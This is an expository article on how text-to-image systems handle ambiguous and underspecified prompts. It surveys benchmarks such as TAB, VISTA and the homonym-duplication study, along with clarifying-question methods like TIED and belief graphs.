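# Clarifying questions and interactive disambiguation for ambiguous text-to-image prompts

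## What a prompt leaves open

An image generator, or text-to-image model, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known generators include Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Midjourney, and newer ones include GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. People often write short prompts, and a short prompt fits many pictures. For example, "a family having breakfast" could describe two parents and a toddler eating pancakes in a bright kitchen, or three generations sharing rice porridge on a balcony. The user's intent is what they want the picture to show, whether or not they mention it in the prompt. The prompt alone rarely determines that intent.

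### How an image generator fills the gaps

Many image generators use a neural network trained to predict noise. Developers add noise to captioned images and adjust the network until it can predict the added noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the system encodes the prompt as a vector (a list of numbers) or a sequence of vectors. It then starts from pure noise and, at each step, subtracts a little of the noise that the network predicts from the current image and the encoded prompt. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the mechanism behind Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Midjourney. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises a closely related method, flow matching, in which the network's output at each step points towards the average of all clean images consistent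 with the current noisy one, given the prompt. If the prompt asks for a breakfast scene, nearly any such scene is consistent with the noise at the start, so the average is a blur. As the noise falls, fewer scenes remain possible and the process settles on one of them.

A text-to-image model samples the finished image $x$ from $p(x \mid c)$, where $c$ is the encoded prompt. The user influences the image only through $c$. Everything else comes from the training data and the starting noise. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) illustrates how one prompt yields drastically different images when only the noise changes.

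If a prompt doesn't mention a table, the generator still has to either draw one in some material or leave it out, because every pixel needs a colour. The same goes for the number of people, their ages and clothes, the food, the light and the camera angle. Generators fill in these details even when the prompt gives them almost no information. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) point out that a generator returns an image even for unfamiliar terms. They found that many unrelated prompts on Midjourney led to closely similar "default images", and an analysis of more than 750,000 images supported this finding. A human illustrator who did not understand a commission would write back to ask about it, but an image generator on its own can only reply with a picture.

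### Ambiguity and underspecification

A prompt is ambiguous when its wording has two or more distinct readings. It is underspecified when it has one reading but leaves open details that matter to the user. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction. "A family having breakfast" is hardly ambiguous, because readers agree on what it means, but it is heavily underspecified. "A family having breakfast by the bank" is also ambiguous, since the bank may be a riverside or a building. An ambiguous phrase has a short list of readings, so one answer usually settles which is meant, but there is no natural limit to the details an underspecified prompt leaves out.

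Papers differ in how they relate ambiguity to underspecification. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the TAB benchmark of ambiguous prompts, treats underspecification as a kind of ambiguity. Its example is "doctor talking to a nurse", which leaves the gender of both people open. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) instead treats ambiguity as a kind of underspecification. Results about "ambiguous prompts" may therefore vary considerably from paper to paper in the kinds of prompts they cover.

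Ambiguity in the narrow sense has several sources. A word may have two senses, like "bat" in "The man picked up the bat", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, where it could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Sentence structure can also be ambiguous, as in "An elephant and a bird flying", where the elephant may or may not be in the air too. The benchmark *LaViSA* (2026) collects 700 sentences with structural ambiguities of this sort, each with two or three readings, and includes a picture generated by DALL-E 3 for every reading. Two annotators matched pictures to readings with over 90 percent accuracy, so the differences between readings are visible in the pictures. A pronoun may also have more than one possible referent, as in "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red", from Mehrabi and colleagues.

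A human reader normally sees only one sensible reading of a figurative prompt, but an image generator may draw the literal one. Given "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", an example from Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), a generator may produce an actual dragon. Their paper, *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, collects 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic and tests five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, on a sample of 193. A language model that can read images graded each picture on four criteria. More than 70 percent of the pictures earned full marks for showing the right subject, and the same was true for producing a coherent scene and for conveying the figurative meaning. Only 33.6 percent earned full marks for keeping the comparison from appearing as an object. Overall scores ranged from 77.4 for DALL-E 2, released in 2022, to 79.3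 for Grok Imagine, which suggests that several years of better image quality have done little to reduce this error.

### Longer prompts and more samples

A longer prompt settles some questions but raises others. "A family of four having pancakes at an oak table" rules out porridge on a balcony but leaves open what is on the pancakes and how dark the oak is. Hutchinson and colleagues explain why any description of reasonable length must omit a great deal. Writers leave out what they take for granted, such as that the people are clothed and that the scene has a light source. Words like "tall" have no fixed measure, and what counts as breakfast depends on the country. Some objects are only implied, such as whatever a monkey uses to cut a cake. Even a complete list of what is in the scene would leave the style, lens and viewpoint open. Extra words can also add ambiguity, as in "a family having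 breakfast with a dog in pyjamas".

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete prompt to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is perfectly accurate but as large as the empire it shows. A prompt that fixed every object, shadow and texture might have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves. Nobody needs such a prompt, because most details do not matter to the person asking, and which ones do depends on what the picture is for. If the breakfast picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food, but nothing in the four-word prompt indicates this. In an experiment by the same researchers, 76 people wrote prompts for pictures they could see the whole time. Their first prompts had a median length of 74 words but still left out details that later questions uncovered.

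The other obvious remedy is to press the button again and wait for a better picture. Hutchinson and colleagues propose a principled form of this which they call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out": the system returns a set of images varied enough to cover the possible interpretations. Repeated samples from the generators that researchers have measured are much less varied than that. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, tested 12 generators on 720,000 images. They used prompts that name a thing without describing it, such as "a cookie in a bakery", and made 100 images from each. A visual question-answering model, which takes an image and a question about it and returns an answer, then reported an attribute such as the shape of the cookie. The diversity score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum,

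$$\hat{H} = \frac{H}{\log_2 |V|},$$

where $V$ is the set of possible values. It is 0 if every cookie has the same shape and 1 if all shapes are equally common. No generator averaged above 0.64 across prompts, and for repeated samples of a single prompt the mean over all generators was 0.44. In their headline example, 98 percent of the cookies were round. Larger models tended to be less diverse.

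At that rate, if samples are independent, a set of four pictures would include a cookie that isn't round about 8 percent of the time. A user who wanted a square cookie would need 35 samples for an even chance of seeing any shape other than round.

Generators can usually draw the alternatives that they leave out by default. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, distinguished what a generator does by default from what it can do on request. One model rarely varied the colour of a refrigerator when the prompt didn't mention colour, but readily produced different colours when the prompt named them. For a proprietary generator whose training data they could inspect, the diversity of the default output correlated with the diversity of the training images at 0.85. Rassin and colleagues trace part of the uniformity to captions. If the caption of a photograph of a round cookie mentions only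 a cookie, the network learns to associate the word with roundness. The public generators in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed since.

Even a perfectly diverse generator would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose the breakfast prompt leaves ten details open and each has four plausible values. There are then over a million combinations ($4^{10}$). Until the user supplies more information, resampling picks among them according to the generator's tendencies, regardless of which one the user wants.

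### Four responses and the points in dispute

A system can handle what a prompt leaves open in four ways. It can ask a clarifying question, such as "How many people are at the table?", and some systems choose the question using a belief graph, which lists the picture's possible contents with a probability and an importance for each. It can show several pictures and let the user choose. It can collect such choices over several turns and learn from them what the user likes. Or it can guess, usually by rewriting the short prompt into a detailed one, and leave the user to correct the result. Supporters of these approaches disagree about when a question is worth the user's time, whether people get better pictures this way and accept the effort, and whether users have a definite picture in mind when they type a prompt. One common answer to the first relies on the value of information, which is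 how much the user's answer is expected to improve the picture. The third matters because if someone who typed "a family having breakfast" had no definite picture in mind, a question about the tablecloth can only prompt them to make up an answer.

### Simulated users and reference images

Thousands of conversations with paid participants would be slow and expensive, so most experiments replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that answers the system's questions about a reference image. The test treats this image as the user's intent. Hahn and colleagues start from an image with a short caption and a long one. They use the short caption as the opening prompt, and the simulated user answers questions from the long caption for up to 15 turns. The researchers then compare the generated image with the reference image. For photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned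 everyday scenes, the opening prompt was the shortest human-written caption, and a language model wrote the long caption.

Pranav M R and colleagues control the missing information more tightly. They take a very detailed description of a photograph, split it into single details, and hide between 1 and 15 of them, with important details more likely to go. A language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. In a breakfast scene the hidden details might be a green apron, burnt toast, a window on the left and a dog under the table. The simulated user has instructions to answer only what the system asks and to volunteer nothing. When the questions end, the system writes its final description $y$, and another language model, the judge, checks this description for each hidden detail. The score is

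$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i},$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i$ is 1 if the detail is present and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, a system that finds the apron, the toast and the dog but misses the window scores 0.75. The no-question condition measures how far guessing goes: an untrained assistant that asked nothing recovered 14.8 percent of the hidden details.

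Simulated users answer more readily than people do. They can answer any question the description covers, and by default they never quit. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore also built an impatient version, which on average answers about two thirds of the permitted questions before it quits. The fixed target is harder to correct for. A real user might be happy with many different breakfasts, or might change their mind on seeing one, but a test with a single reference image counts every departure from it as an error. The same researchers acknowledge that recovered details and similarity scores cannot establish that a user would be more satisfied.

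Two kinds of score are common for the pictures themselves. One relies on a visual question-answering model. VQAScore, as Teotia and colleagues explain it, is the probability that such a model answers "Yes" to "Does this figure show {text}?", where {text} is the description. Mehrabi and colleagues more simply counted how often the model answered "Yes". Their counts correlated with human judgements at 0.83 for one generator and 0.75 for another. The usefulness of such a score depends heavily on where the question comes from. If the question is taken from the words of the island prompt, it becomes whether a dragon is visible, and Ma and colleagues show that this gives a high score to the wrong picture. Mehrabi and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about the intended reading, such as "is the elephant flying?".

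The other kind of score is embedding similarity. A neural network converts each image $a$ into a vector $e(a)$ of length 1, and the similarity of images $a$ and $b$ is $e(a)^{\top} e(b)$, which reaches 1 when the vectors are identical. Hahn and colleagues compute it with DINOv2, a network trained on images. Some networks also embed text, so researchers can use them to compare a description with an image. Embedding similarity measures overall likeness and does not list what is wrong. Rassin and colleagues similarly criticise older diversity measures built on such features, under which two bottles that differ only in colour count as nearly identical. A high similarity is misleading if the user cared only about the colour.

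Values on the two scales also aren't directly comparable. In Hahn and colleagues' COCO test, pictures generated directly from the opening prompt scored 0.52 on DINOv2 similarity but only 0.30 on VQAScore. The researchers also asked people which of four systems came closest to the reference image, and they report that the human ratings validate the DINOv2 scores. On their own set of design images, the DINOv2 scores and the human ratings put the systems in the same order. On COCO the two middle systems change places, though the gap between them is small. VQAScore gives the same order as the human raters on both sets.

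## Benchmarks of ambiguous prompts and what they show

To test whether a system can resolve an ambiguity, researchers need prompts with their possible readings listed in advance. The Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark (TAB) contains 1,200 such prompts, with 4,690 readings in total. It first appeared in the 2022 preprint with the flying elephant. The results below follow the peer-reviewed version, *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which changes a few of the claims.

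### The prompts in TAB

TAB is based on LAVA, a 2015 collection of 237 ambiguous sentences with pictures and videos that show their 498 readings. Mehrabi and colleagues kept the 112 sentences that suited their purpose, for example because a still picture could show them. They replaced proper names with "the girl" and "the boy", expanded the range of objects beyond LAVA's three, and added 1,088 prompts of their own. One expert wrote the readings and two others checked them.

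| Type | Prompts | Example | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 74 | The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate | Whether the plate is with the girl or on the shelf |
| Verb phrase | 243 | The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake | Who is holding the cake |
| Conjunction | 127 | The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird | Whether the bird is red too |
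| Anaphora | 21 | The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red | Which animal is red |
| Ellipsis | 45 | The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat. | Whether the cat eats the rabbit or the wolf eats the cat |
| Fairness | 355 | An image of a doctor | The doctor's sex, age and skin colour |
| Complex, combined and miscellaneous | 335 | Porcelain egg container | Whether the egg or the container is porcelain |

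Anaphora here means a pronoun with two possible referents, and ellipsis means a sentence with missing words that the reader must supply. The last row, an addition to the six main types, includes longer versions of simple prompts, such as "The girl waved at the old man and woman gracefully to show respect", and prompts that mix two types. In "The police threatened the doctor with a gun", for example, it is unclear who has the gun and what either person looks like.

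The "fairness" prompts are underspecified rather than ambiguous. Mehrabi and colleagues included them because a generator that fills the gap with male doctors and female nurses repeats a stereotype. They made the prompts by filling templates with activities ("a person eating") or occupations ("an image of a doctor"). Each reading specifies only one attribute (male or female, young or old, dark or light skin), so none describes an old woman with dark skin. These prompts make up 30 percent of TAB, so an average over the whole benchmark partly measures performance on underspecified prompts.

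Each entry has four parts. For "An elephant and a bird flying" they are:

- **Prompt:** An elephant and a bird flying
- **Readings:** the elephant is flying; the elephant is not flying
- **Common sense:** no for the first reading, yes for the second
- **Questions:** is the elephant flying?; is the elephant not flying?

The questions serve as reference answers for a system that has to write a clarifying question, and a visual question-answering model uses them to check the finished picture. The experiments did not use the common-sense labels. In the preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues explain that they did not simply use common sense to choose a reading because sometimes every reading is sensible, and sometimes the user wants the odd one. An illustrator of children's books, for example, might well want the elephant in the air.

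Most TAB prompts follow a few sentence patterns. Nearly every anaphora prompt, for example, has someone doing something to two things, followed by "it is" and an adjective. This makes the readings easy to list and check, but a system can also do well by learning the patterns. TAB has no main type for words with two senses, although the paper opens with an example of one ("a picture of cricket").

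### TIED, an early test of asking

The same paper tests a way to resolve the ambiguity in the prompts, Text-to-ImagE Disambiguation (TIED), which puts a language model between the user and the image generator. In the first version, QA-TIED, the language model writes a clarifying question, and the system appends the user's answer to the prompt. Given "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green", the model might ask whether the bird is green. If the user confirms this, the generator receives the original sentence followed by "The bird is green." The user leaves irrelevant questions unanswered.

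In the second version, VS-TIED, the language model lists possible readings and the user picks one. VS stands for "visual setup", but the user chooses between sentences, not pictures.

The language models were GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, OPT with 350 million and GPT-neo with 2.7 billion. All three were small even for 2022. They learned the task from six worked examples in their input, one for each main type of ambiguity and none from TAB. One example pairs "The boy sits next to the basket with a cat" with the question "Is the cat in the basket?".

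Mehrabi and colleagues first compared the models' output with the questions and readings in TAB, using two measures of word overlap that run from 0 to 1. BLEU counts runs of up to four words that also occur in the reference text. Their version of ROUGE counts single words, and combines the share of output words found in the reference with the share of reference words found in the output. Each cell below gives BLEU, then ROUGE, over the whole benchmark.

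| What the model wrote | GPT-2 | GPT-neo | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.59 |
| Several questions | 0.31 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.41 / 0.58 |
| A list of readings | 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.60 |

Mehrabi and colleagues consider these scores reasonable. They think lists of readings score lower because there are more ways to describe a scene than to ask about it. However, word overlap is a weak test of whether a question is useful. For "An image of a cook", one model asked "is the cook in the kitchen?", which doesn't help establish who the cook is. That question still gets a ROUGE score of about 0.55 against a reference such as "is the cook a female?", because the two share their first three words. This is close to GPT-neo's average of 0.59 on the fairness prompts.

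Other outputs were equally unhelpful. "An image of a dancer" led to "is the dancer dancing?", and "An image of a biologist" led to "is the animal a mammal?". Small changes in wording also affected the output. For a ladybug sitting next to a girl eating a vegetable, the model generated the right question, whether the ladybug was eating the vegetable. When the researchers replaced the ladybug with a giraffe, the model only turned the whole sentence into a question.

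The scores also varied greatly by type of ambiguity. GPT-neo's BLEU score was 0.75 on verb phrases and 0.06 on prepositional phrases. In a separate experiment, GPT-2 saw only anaphora examples before being tested on anaphora. Its BLEU score was a perfect 1.0 with four examples, 0.20 with five and 1.0 again with six. GPT-2 was probably copying a sentence pattern that the fifth example disrupted, since a model that understood the ambiguity would not lose most of its score because of one more example. All three models did worse on longer, more complex versions of simple prompts, with GPT-neo's BLEU score falling from 0.48 to 0.34.

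Because of these doubts about overlap scores, the researchers also had a person act as the user with GPT-neo. The person treated each reading in turn as the intended one and answered GPT-neo's question only if it helped. Across the six types, the share of helpful questions correlated with ROUGE at 0.86 and with BLEU at 0.55. ROUGE therefore gives a fair idea of which types are easier for a model, though a correlation over six points is not strong evidence.

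### Pictures before and after clarification

The researchers then tested whether the answers improved the pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E (the 2022 version) and DALL-E Mega, an open model, each made four pictures from the original prompt and four from the clarified one. ViLT, a visual question-answering model, graded the pictures using TAB's yes-or-no questions. For human ratings, the researchers showed each of 400 pictures to three paid workers, who answered the same kind of question. The workers agreed closely with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). ViLT's grades correlated more strongly with the workers' answers for DALL-E Mega (0.83) than for OpenAI's DALL-E (0.75).

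Clarification raised the share of faithful pictures by an average of more than 11 percent. Suppose a prompt has two mutually exclusive readings, each intended equally often, and a generator always draws the same one. The generator would be right half the time, and a perfect clarifying answer and accurate drawing would raise its success rate from 50 to 100 percent. The actual gain was far smaller. The generators often failed to draw what the clarified prompt described, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

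The results for individual types of ambiguity support this explanation. Clarification made the pictures worse for prepositional phrases, which Mehrabi and colleagues attribute to the generators' general trouble with prepositions. If a generator cannot reliably place a plate on a shelf, another sentence about the plate and the shelf may only make the picture worse. Ellipsis prompts stayed difficult because they require several creatures in a complicated arrangement. In the preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues reported that pictures for some of these prompts succeeded less often than expected by chance, but the published version omits this comparison.

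The researchers also wondered whether the clarified prompts were too clumsy, since each was an ambiguous sentence with a correction attached. Using another language model to rewrite them as more natural text brought a very slight improvement that was not significant.

The gain applies only to cases where the question was worth answering. GPT-neo's single questions led to 812 clarified readings, and the pictures for QA-TIED came from these. The comparison left out cases where the user did not answer a bad question, although a real user would have read those questions too, for no benefit. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a useful answer, which is larger than the overall benefit of a system that asks questions.

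Current language models write far better questions than GPT-2 did, and current generators follow instructions about position more reliably than the older ones did, so the 11 percent figure is best treated as a record of what was possible in 2022. Appending the answer to the prompt does not depend on a particular language model or generator, and a better generator should make a correct answer more valuable.

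### Two senses in one picture

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, tested the kind of ambiguity that TAB mostly leaves out. Their prompts are single homonyms, words with two or more unrelated meanings, such as "palm" or "trunk". A person who reads "palm" assumes the writer meant one or the other, even if unsure which. An image generator can draw both at once, for example a tree whose leaves form a hand. Kaskov and colleagues call this homonym duplication.

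They trace it to how a generator encodes text. The network that turns a word into a vector was trained on the word in all its senses, and earlier research indicates that the vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. Normally, the surrounding words shift the sum towards one sense. The one-word prompt "palm" has no surrounding words, so the generator may receive a vector that represents both the tree and the hand.

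To build the benchmark, the researchers had two language models propose 330 homonyms with 765 meanings. Three linguists then removed meanings that were rare, hard to draw or hard to tell apart. "Orange" was unsuitable because the fruit has the colour that shares its name. The final list has 171 words. Eleven diffusion models drew each word 50 times, which gave 94,050 pictures. Paid annotators marked which of the listed meanings each picture showed.

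The main measure is the homonym duplication rate,

$$\text{HDR} = \frac{100\%}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $d_n$ is 1 if picture $n$ shows more than one meaning and 0 otherwise. A second measure is the share of pictures that show none of the listed meanings. The first three columns of figures below come from the annotators. The last is calculated from them and gives duplicates as a share of the pictures that show at least one listed meaning.

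| Generator | No listed meaning (%) | One meaning (%) | Two or more (%) | Duplicates among pictures with a meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView 4 | 25.3 | 71.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28.5 | 68.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| PixArt Sigma | 25.6 | 70.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 13.7 | 81.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12.3 | 83.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Flux 1 dev | 10.6 | 84.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
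| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.4 | 87.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| PixArt Alpha | 29.7 | 64.8 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Flux 1 schnell | 9.9 | 84.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Kandinsky 3 | 11.9 | 82.0 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Playground 2.5 | 9.1 | 83.9 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

Kaskov and colleagues suspect that CogView 4 has the lowest rate partly because it so often draws none of the meanings. This explains only part of the difference, since CogView 4 still has the lowest rate without those pictures (last column). The rate did not correlate with generator size.

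On average, about 5 percent of the pictures showed two meanings, but the rate varied widely between words. It was 59.5 percent for "heel", 57.4 percent for "diamond" and 42.2 percent for "capital", but only 2.5 percent for "crane" and 0.5 percent for "bank". A low rate usually means that the generators settled on one meaning without any information about which one the user wanted, so it does not show that they handled the word well. When the prompt was "bat", 87.3 percent of the pictures showed the animal and 38.5 percent showed Batman, but none showed a baseball bat.

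A smaller experiment in the same paper measures how often image generators draw the wrong meaning. It uses 37 Russian terms that each have one meaning but become homonyms when translated into English. Many image generators work best in English, so systems often translate prompts from other languages first. For example, the Russian words for a metal nail and a fingernail both become "nail". Because the Russian word determines the intended meaning, the researchers could count errors. Playground 2.5 drew an unintended meaning in 50 percent of the pictures. For "nail", it always drew a fingernail, even when the user had asked for a metal nail. Similarly, it drew storage barrels when the user had asked for a gun barrel. A generator that always draws the same one of two meanings would also be expected to have a 50 percent error rate.

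Wrong guesses are therefore a much bigger problem for users than double images, at least for these words. One question, such as "Do you mean the kind you hammer?", would show which meaning the user intended. Kaskov and colleagues found that prompt expansion lowered both kinds of error, but they did not test clarifying questions.

Automatic grading worked less well here than in TAB. Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can read images, judged each picture ten times, and the researchers counted a duplicate only if all ten verdicts agreed. The best correlation with the human labels was 0.37. The model and the annotators agreed on about 92 percent of the pictures, but the annotators found no duplicate in 95 percent, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them more often than the model did.

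Judging which meanings of a word a picture shows is also harder than checking whether a bird is green. One picture for "bark" shows a catlike animal emerging from tree bark. Cats do not bark, but some viewers might think of a dog and count the sound as a second meaning. Even with up to nine people judging each picture, they did not reach the required level of agreement on about one picture in ten.

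### Prompts that people read in only one way

TAB gives all readings of a prompt equal standing, but people often find one reading much more natural than the others. In *Visualizing Ambiguity*, Elsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how generators and people interpret the same prompts. They gave several diffusion models prompts with different types of linguistic ambiguity and published the prompts and pictures as the Visual Linguistic Ambiguity Benchmark (V-LAB). They describe the study as preliminary and exploratory, so it is better suited to finding kinds of error than to ranking generators. They propose guidelines for writing prompts, which leaves avoiding ambiguity to the user. Elsharif's doctoral dissertation, *Bridging AI and Culture*, lists complex syntax, figurative language and words with several senses as the areas in which generators struggle.

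Some pronouns are grammatically ambiguous but clear to people. In "The dog stole the sausage because it was hungry", the word "it" could grammatically refer to the sausage, but nobody reads it that way, so a clarifying question would annoy most users. *Picturing Ambiguity*, by Park, Janecek and colleagues, introduces WinoVis, a dataset for testing whether image generators can resolve pronouns. It adapts the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of whether language models can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers used heat maps that link words in a prompt to regions of the picture.

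The same is true of figurative prompts such as the island shaped like a fat dragon. Ma and colleagues' VISTA benchmark contains 660 similes, 580 metaphors that state both the subject and the comparison, 390 metaphors that state only the comparison, and 300 idioms. Its prompts come from books, websites, existing datasets, human writers and language models, so they are less uniform than those in TAB.

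The overall score for a picture is

$$V = \frac{100}{3}\,(0.3\,s + 0.3\,a + 0.2\,c + 0.2\,m),$$

where $s$, $a$, $c$ and $m$ are the marks, from 0 to 3, for the right subject, the absence of the comparison as an object, a coherent scene and the figurative meaning. A picture of an island with a real dragon on it could score 3 on everything except $a$ and still reach 70 out of 100. That is how all five generators could average in the high seventies although 57.9 percent of their pictures scored 0 or 1 on $a$.

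To test whether ordinary grading would catch this error, Ma and colleagues used 40 prompts and the 200 pictures that five generators made from them. A language model wrote questions from the words of each prompt, without being told which words were figurative. On these questions, 84 percent of the pictures had a perfect score, and the scores had almost no correlation with the VISTA scores (−0.04). GPT-Image-2 ranked first on the ordinary questions and fourth on VISTA, while Grok Imagine ranked fifth on the ordinary questions and first on VISTA. The generators' VISTA averages for these prompts are within five points of each other, so their exact order means little. The lack of correlation across the 200 pictures is better evidence that the two methods measure different things.

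Twelve people also graded 30 of the pictures. Their average scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.94, though the two differed by 6.3 points on a typical picture.

Ma and colleagues then tested a remedy that does not require asking the user a question. If a language model classifies the prompt as figurative, it identifies the subject and the comparison, then instructs the generator to keep the subject, leave out the comparison as an object, and express its qualities another way. For a sunset compared to wine, one generator had put a glass of wine in the foreground. With the added instructions, it drew a crimson sky and no glass. The average score over the five generators rose from 78.7 to 86.6, and the score for avoiding the literal object rose by 1.08 points out of 3. A general instruction not to add unsupported content raised the overall score by only 1.3 points and did not improve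 the score for avoiding the literal object. The improvement therefore came from identifying the figurative words, which the language model could do from the prompt alone.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

Telling these two situations apart is a separate skill. A system should ask who is holding the birthday cake, because the sentence leaves this unclear, but it should work out for itself that the island is not a dragon. TAB cannot test this skill because all of its prompts are ambiguous. TIED writes a question for every prompt, and TAB would not penalize a system that also did so for unambiguous ones. Mehrabi and colleagues leave the detection of ambiguity to future work.

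VISTA has a similar gap. Its remedy first classifies a prompt as figurative or literal, but every prompt in the benchmark is figurative. The scores therefore don't measure how often the system would misread a literal prompt and remove, for example, a dragon that the user wanted. The homonym benchmark also contains only words chosen for their ambiguity.

The lists of readings also limit the benchmarks. In TIED, the person who played the user had to adopt a reading from TAB's list, but a real user might want both the bird and the butterfly to be green, or might not care. For the homonym "tip", 83.5 percent of the pictures showed none of the listed meanings. Some of these are probably failures by the generators, but others may show a meaning that the linguists had removed or overlooked.

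Fixed lists are less of a problem in tests with a simulated user, such as DesignBench (a set of design images by Hahn and colleagues) and the hidden-detail test by Pranav M R and colleagues. Both score the information a system gets by asking. But the hidden-detail test always removes at least one detail, so it too never gives the system a complete request. To test whether a system detects ambiguity, a benchmark would have to pair "The girl looks at the boy holding a green bag" with an unambiguous sentence such as "The girl, who is holding a green bag, looks at the boy", and deduct points for asking who has the bag in the second.

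## The case for asking in words before drawing

If someone asks for "an image of a dog in a park", the system has to guess the kind of dog and the time of day. Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this example in a summary of their work for general readers. They argue that the system should ask about uncertain details before it draws and show the user what it has assumed. They object to the usual routine, in which the user looks at the result, rewrites the prompt and tries again.

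The argument assumes that users are poor judges of what they have left out. The dog's owner may know which dog they mean and not think to mention the breed. *T2I-Copilot* (2025), which describes another system that asks before drawing, adds that users may not know how a model will interpret their words. They therefore cannot tell which omissions the model will fill in correctly. A question draws their attention to an omission before the image is generated, when it is easier to fix.

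A short answer can change a picture a great deal. *ProactGen* (2026) applies the same idea to video. In one example, the prompt describes a man who "speaks into microphones", with another man partly visible. The system's first draft showed him holding a single microphone and left out the second man. The system then asked whether there was one microphone or several. After the answer, "multiple microphones held toward him", the final video showed an interview instead of a monologue and included the second man.

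TIED only had to distinguish a few readings of a sentence, but to ask about "a family having breakfast", a system first needs a list of the details the prompt leaves open and a way to rank them. Hahn and colleagues use a belief graph for this.

### What a belief graph contains

A language model builds the graph from the prompt. It starts with entities, the things the picture may contain, and sorts them into three kinds. Explicit entities appear in the prompt, like the family and the breakfast. Implicit entities are things the prompt suggests without mentioning. A breakfast, for example, usually involves a table, plates and perhaps a fork. Background entities make up the setting, such as the room.

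Each entity has a probability of being in the picture and an importance score, which estimates how much it matters to ask about it. In the breakfast example from Hahn and colleagues, the family is certain to be there because the user asked for it, while a fork has a probability of 35 percent.

The model then lists attributes for each entity, with several possible values and a probability for each value. In the graph, for instance, the breakfast's cuisine has a 9 percent probability of being American. Finally, the model lists relations between entities, such as whether the family is sitting at the table or standing around it. Attributes and relations have importance scores too.

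The user sees all this in an interface beside the pictures. A figure in the first version of the paper shows the entry for a cartoon rabbit that is chasing a dog:

| Attribute of the rabbit | Most likely value | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | Yes | 85 |
| Origin | Europe | 81 |
| Colour | White | 61 |
| Size | Big | 52 |

The user can say whether the rabbit should be in the image, and can open a menu beside each attribute to change its value. Someone who wants a brown rabbit can correct the colour without waiting for a question about it.

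The figure also shows that a list built from general knowledge can include details that barely affect the image. A viewer could hardly tell a European rabbit from any other in a cartoon, so it matters little whether the 81 percent is right. Size is visible, and the system assigns nearly equal probabilities to the options for it.

### Why the system asks about the cuisine first

The graph for even a simple scene can be large. Ten entities with five attributes each give 50 attributes before counting any relations. Few people would answer 50 questions about a breakfast scene, so the system needs to choose which ones to ask.

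One of Hahn and colleagues' agents does this with a formula that combines importance and uncertainty. The calculation below uses a simple score of that type, the importance multiplied by the entropy:

$$S = I \times H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here $I$ is the importance of an item, $p_i$ is the probability of its $i$-th possible value, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the system is sure of the value and largest when all values are equally likely.

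Only the 9 percent for American cuisine and the 35 percent for the fork come from the paper. The other figures are made up for illustration. Suppose seven other cuisines each have a probability of 13 percent, and the table is equally likely to be made of any of eight woods.

| Item | Uncertainty $H$ (bits) | Importance $I$ | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisine of the breakfast | 2.99 | 0.9 | 2.69 |
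| Type of wood of the table | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Whether there is a fork | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Whether the family is human (99% yes) | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Multiplying uncertainty by importance ranks the question about the cuisine far above those about the wood and whether the family is human. The system is about equally uncertain about the cuisine and the wood, so ranking by uncertainty alone would put the wood first by only a hundredth of a bit. Ranking by importance alone would favor asking whether the family is human, which matters enormously but is hardly in doubt.

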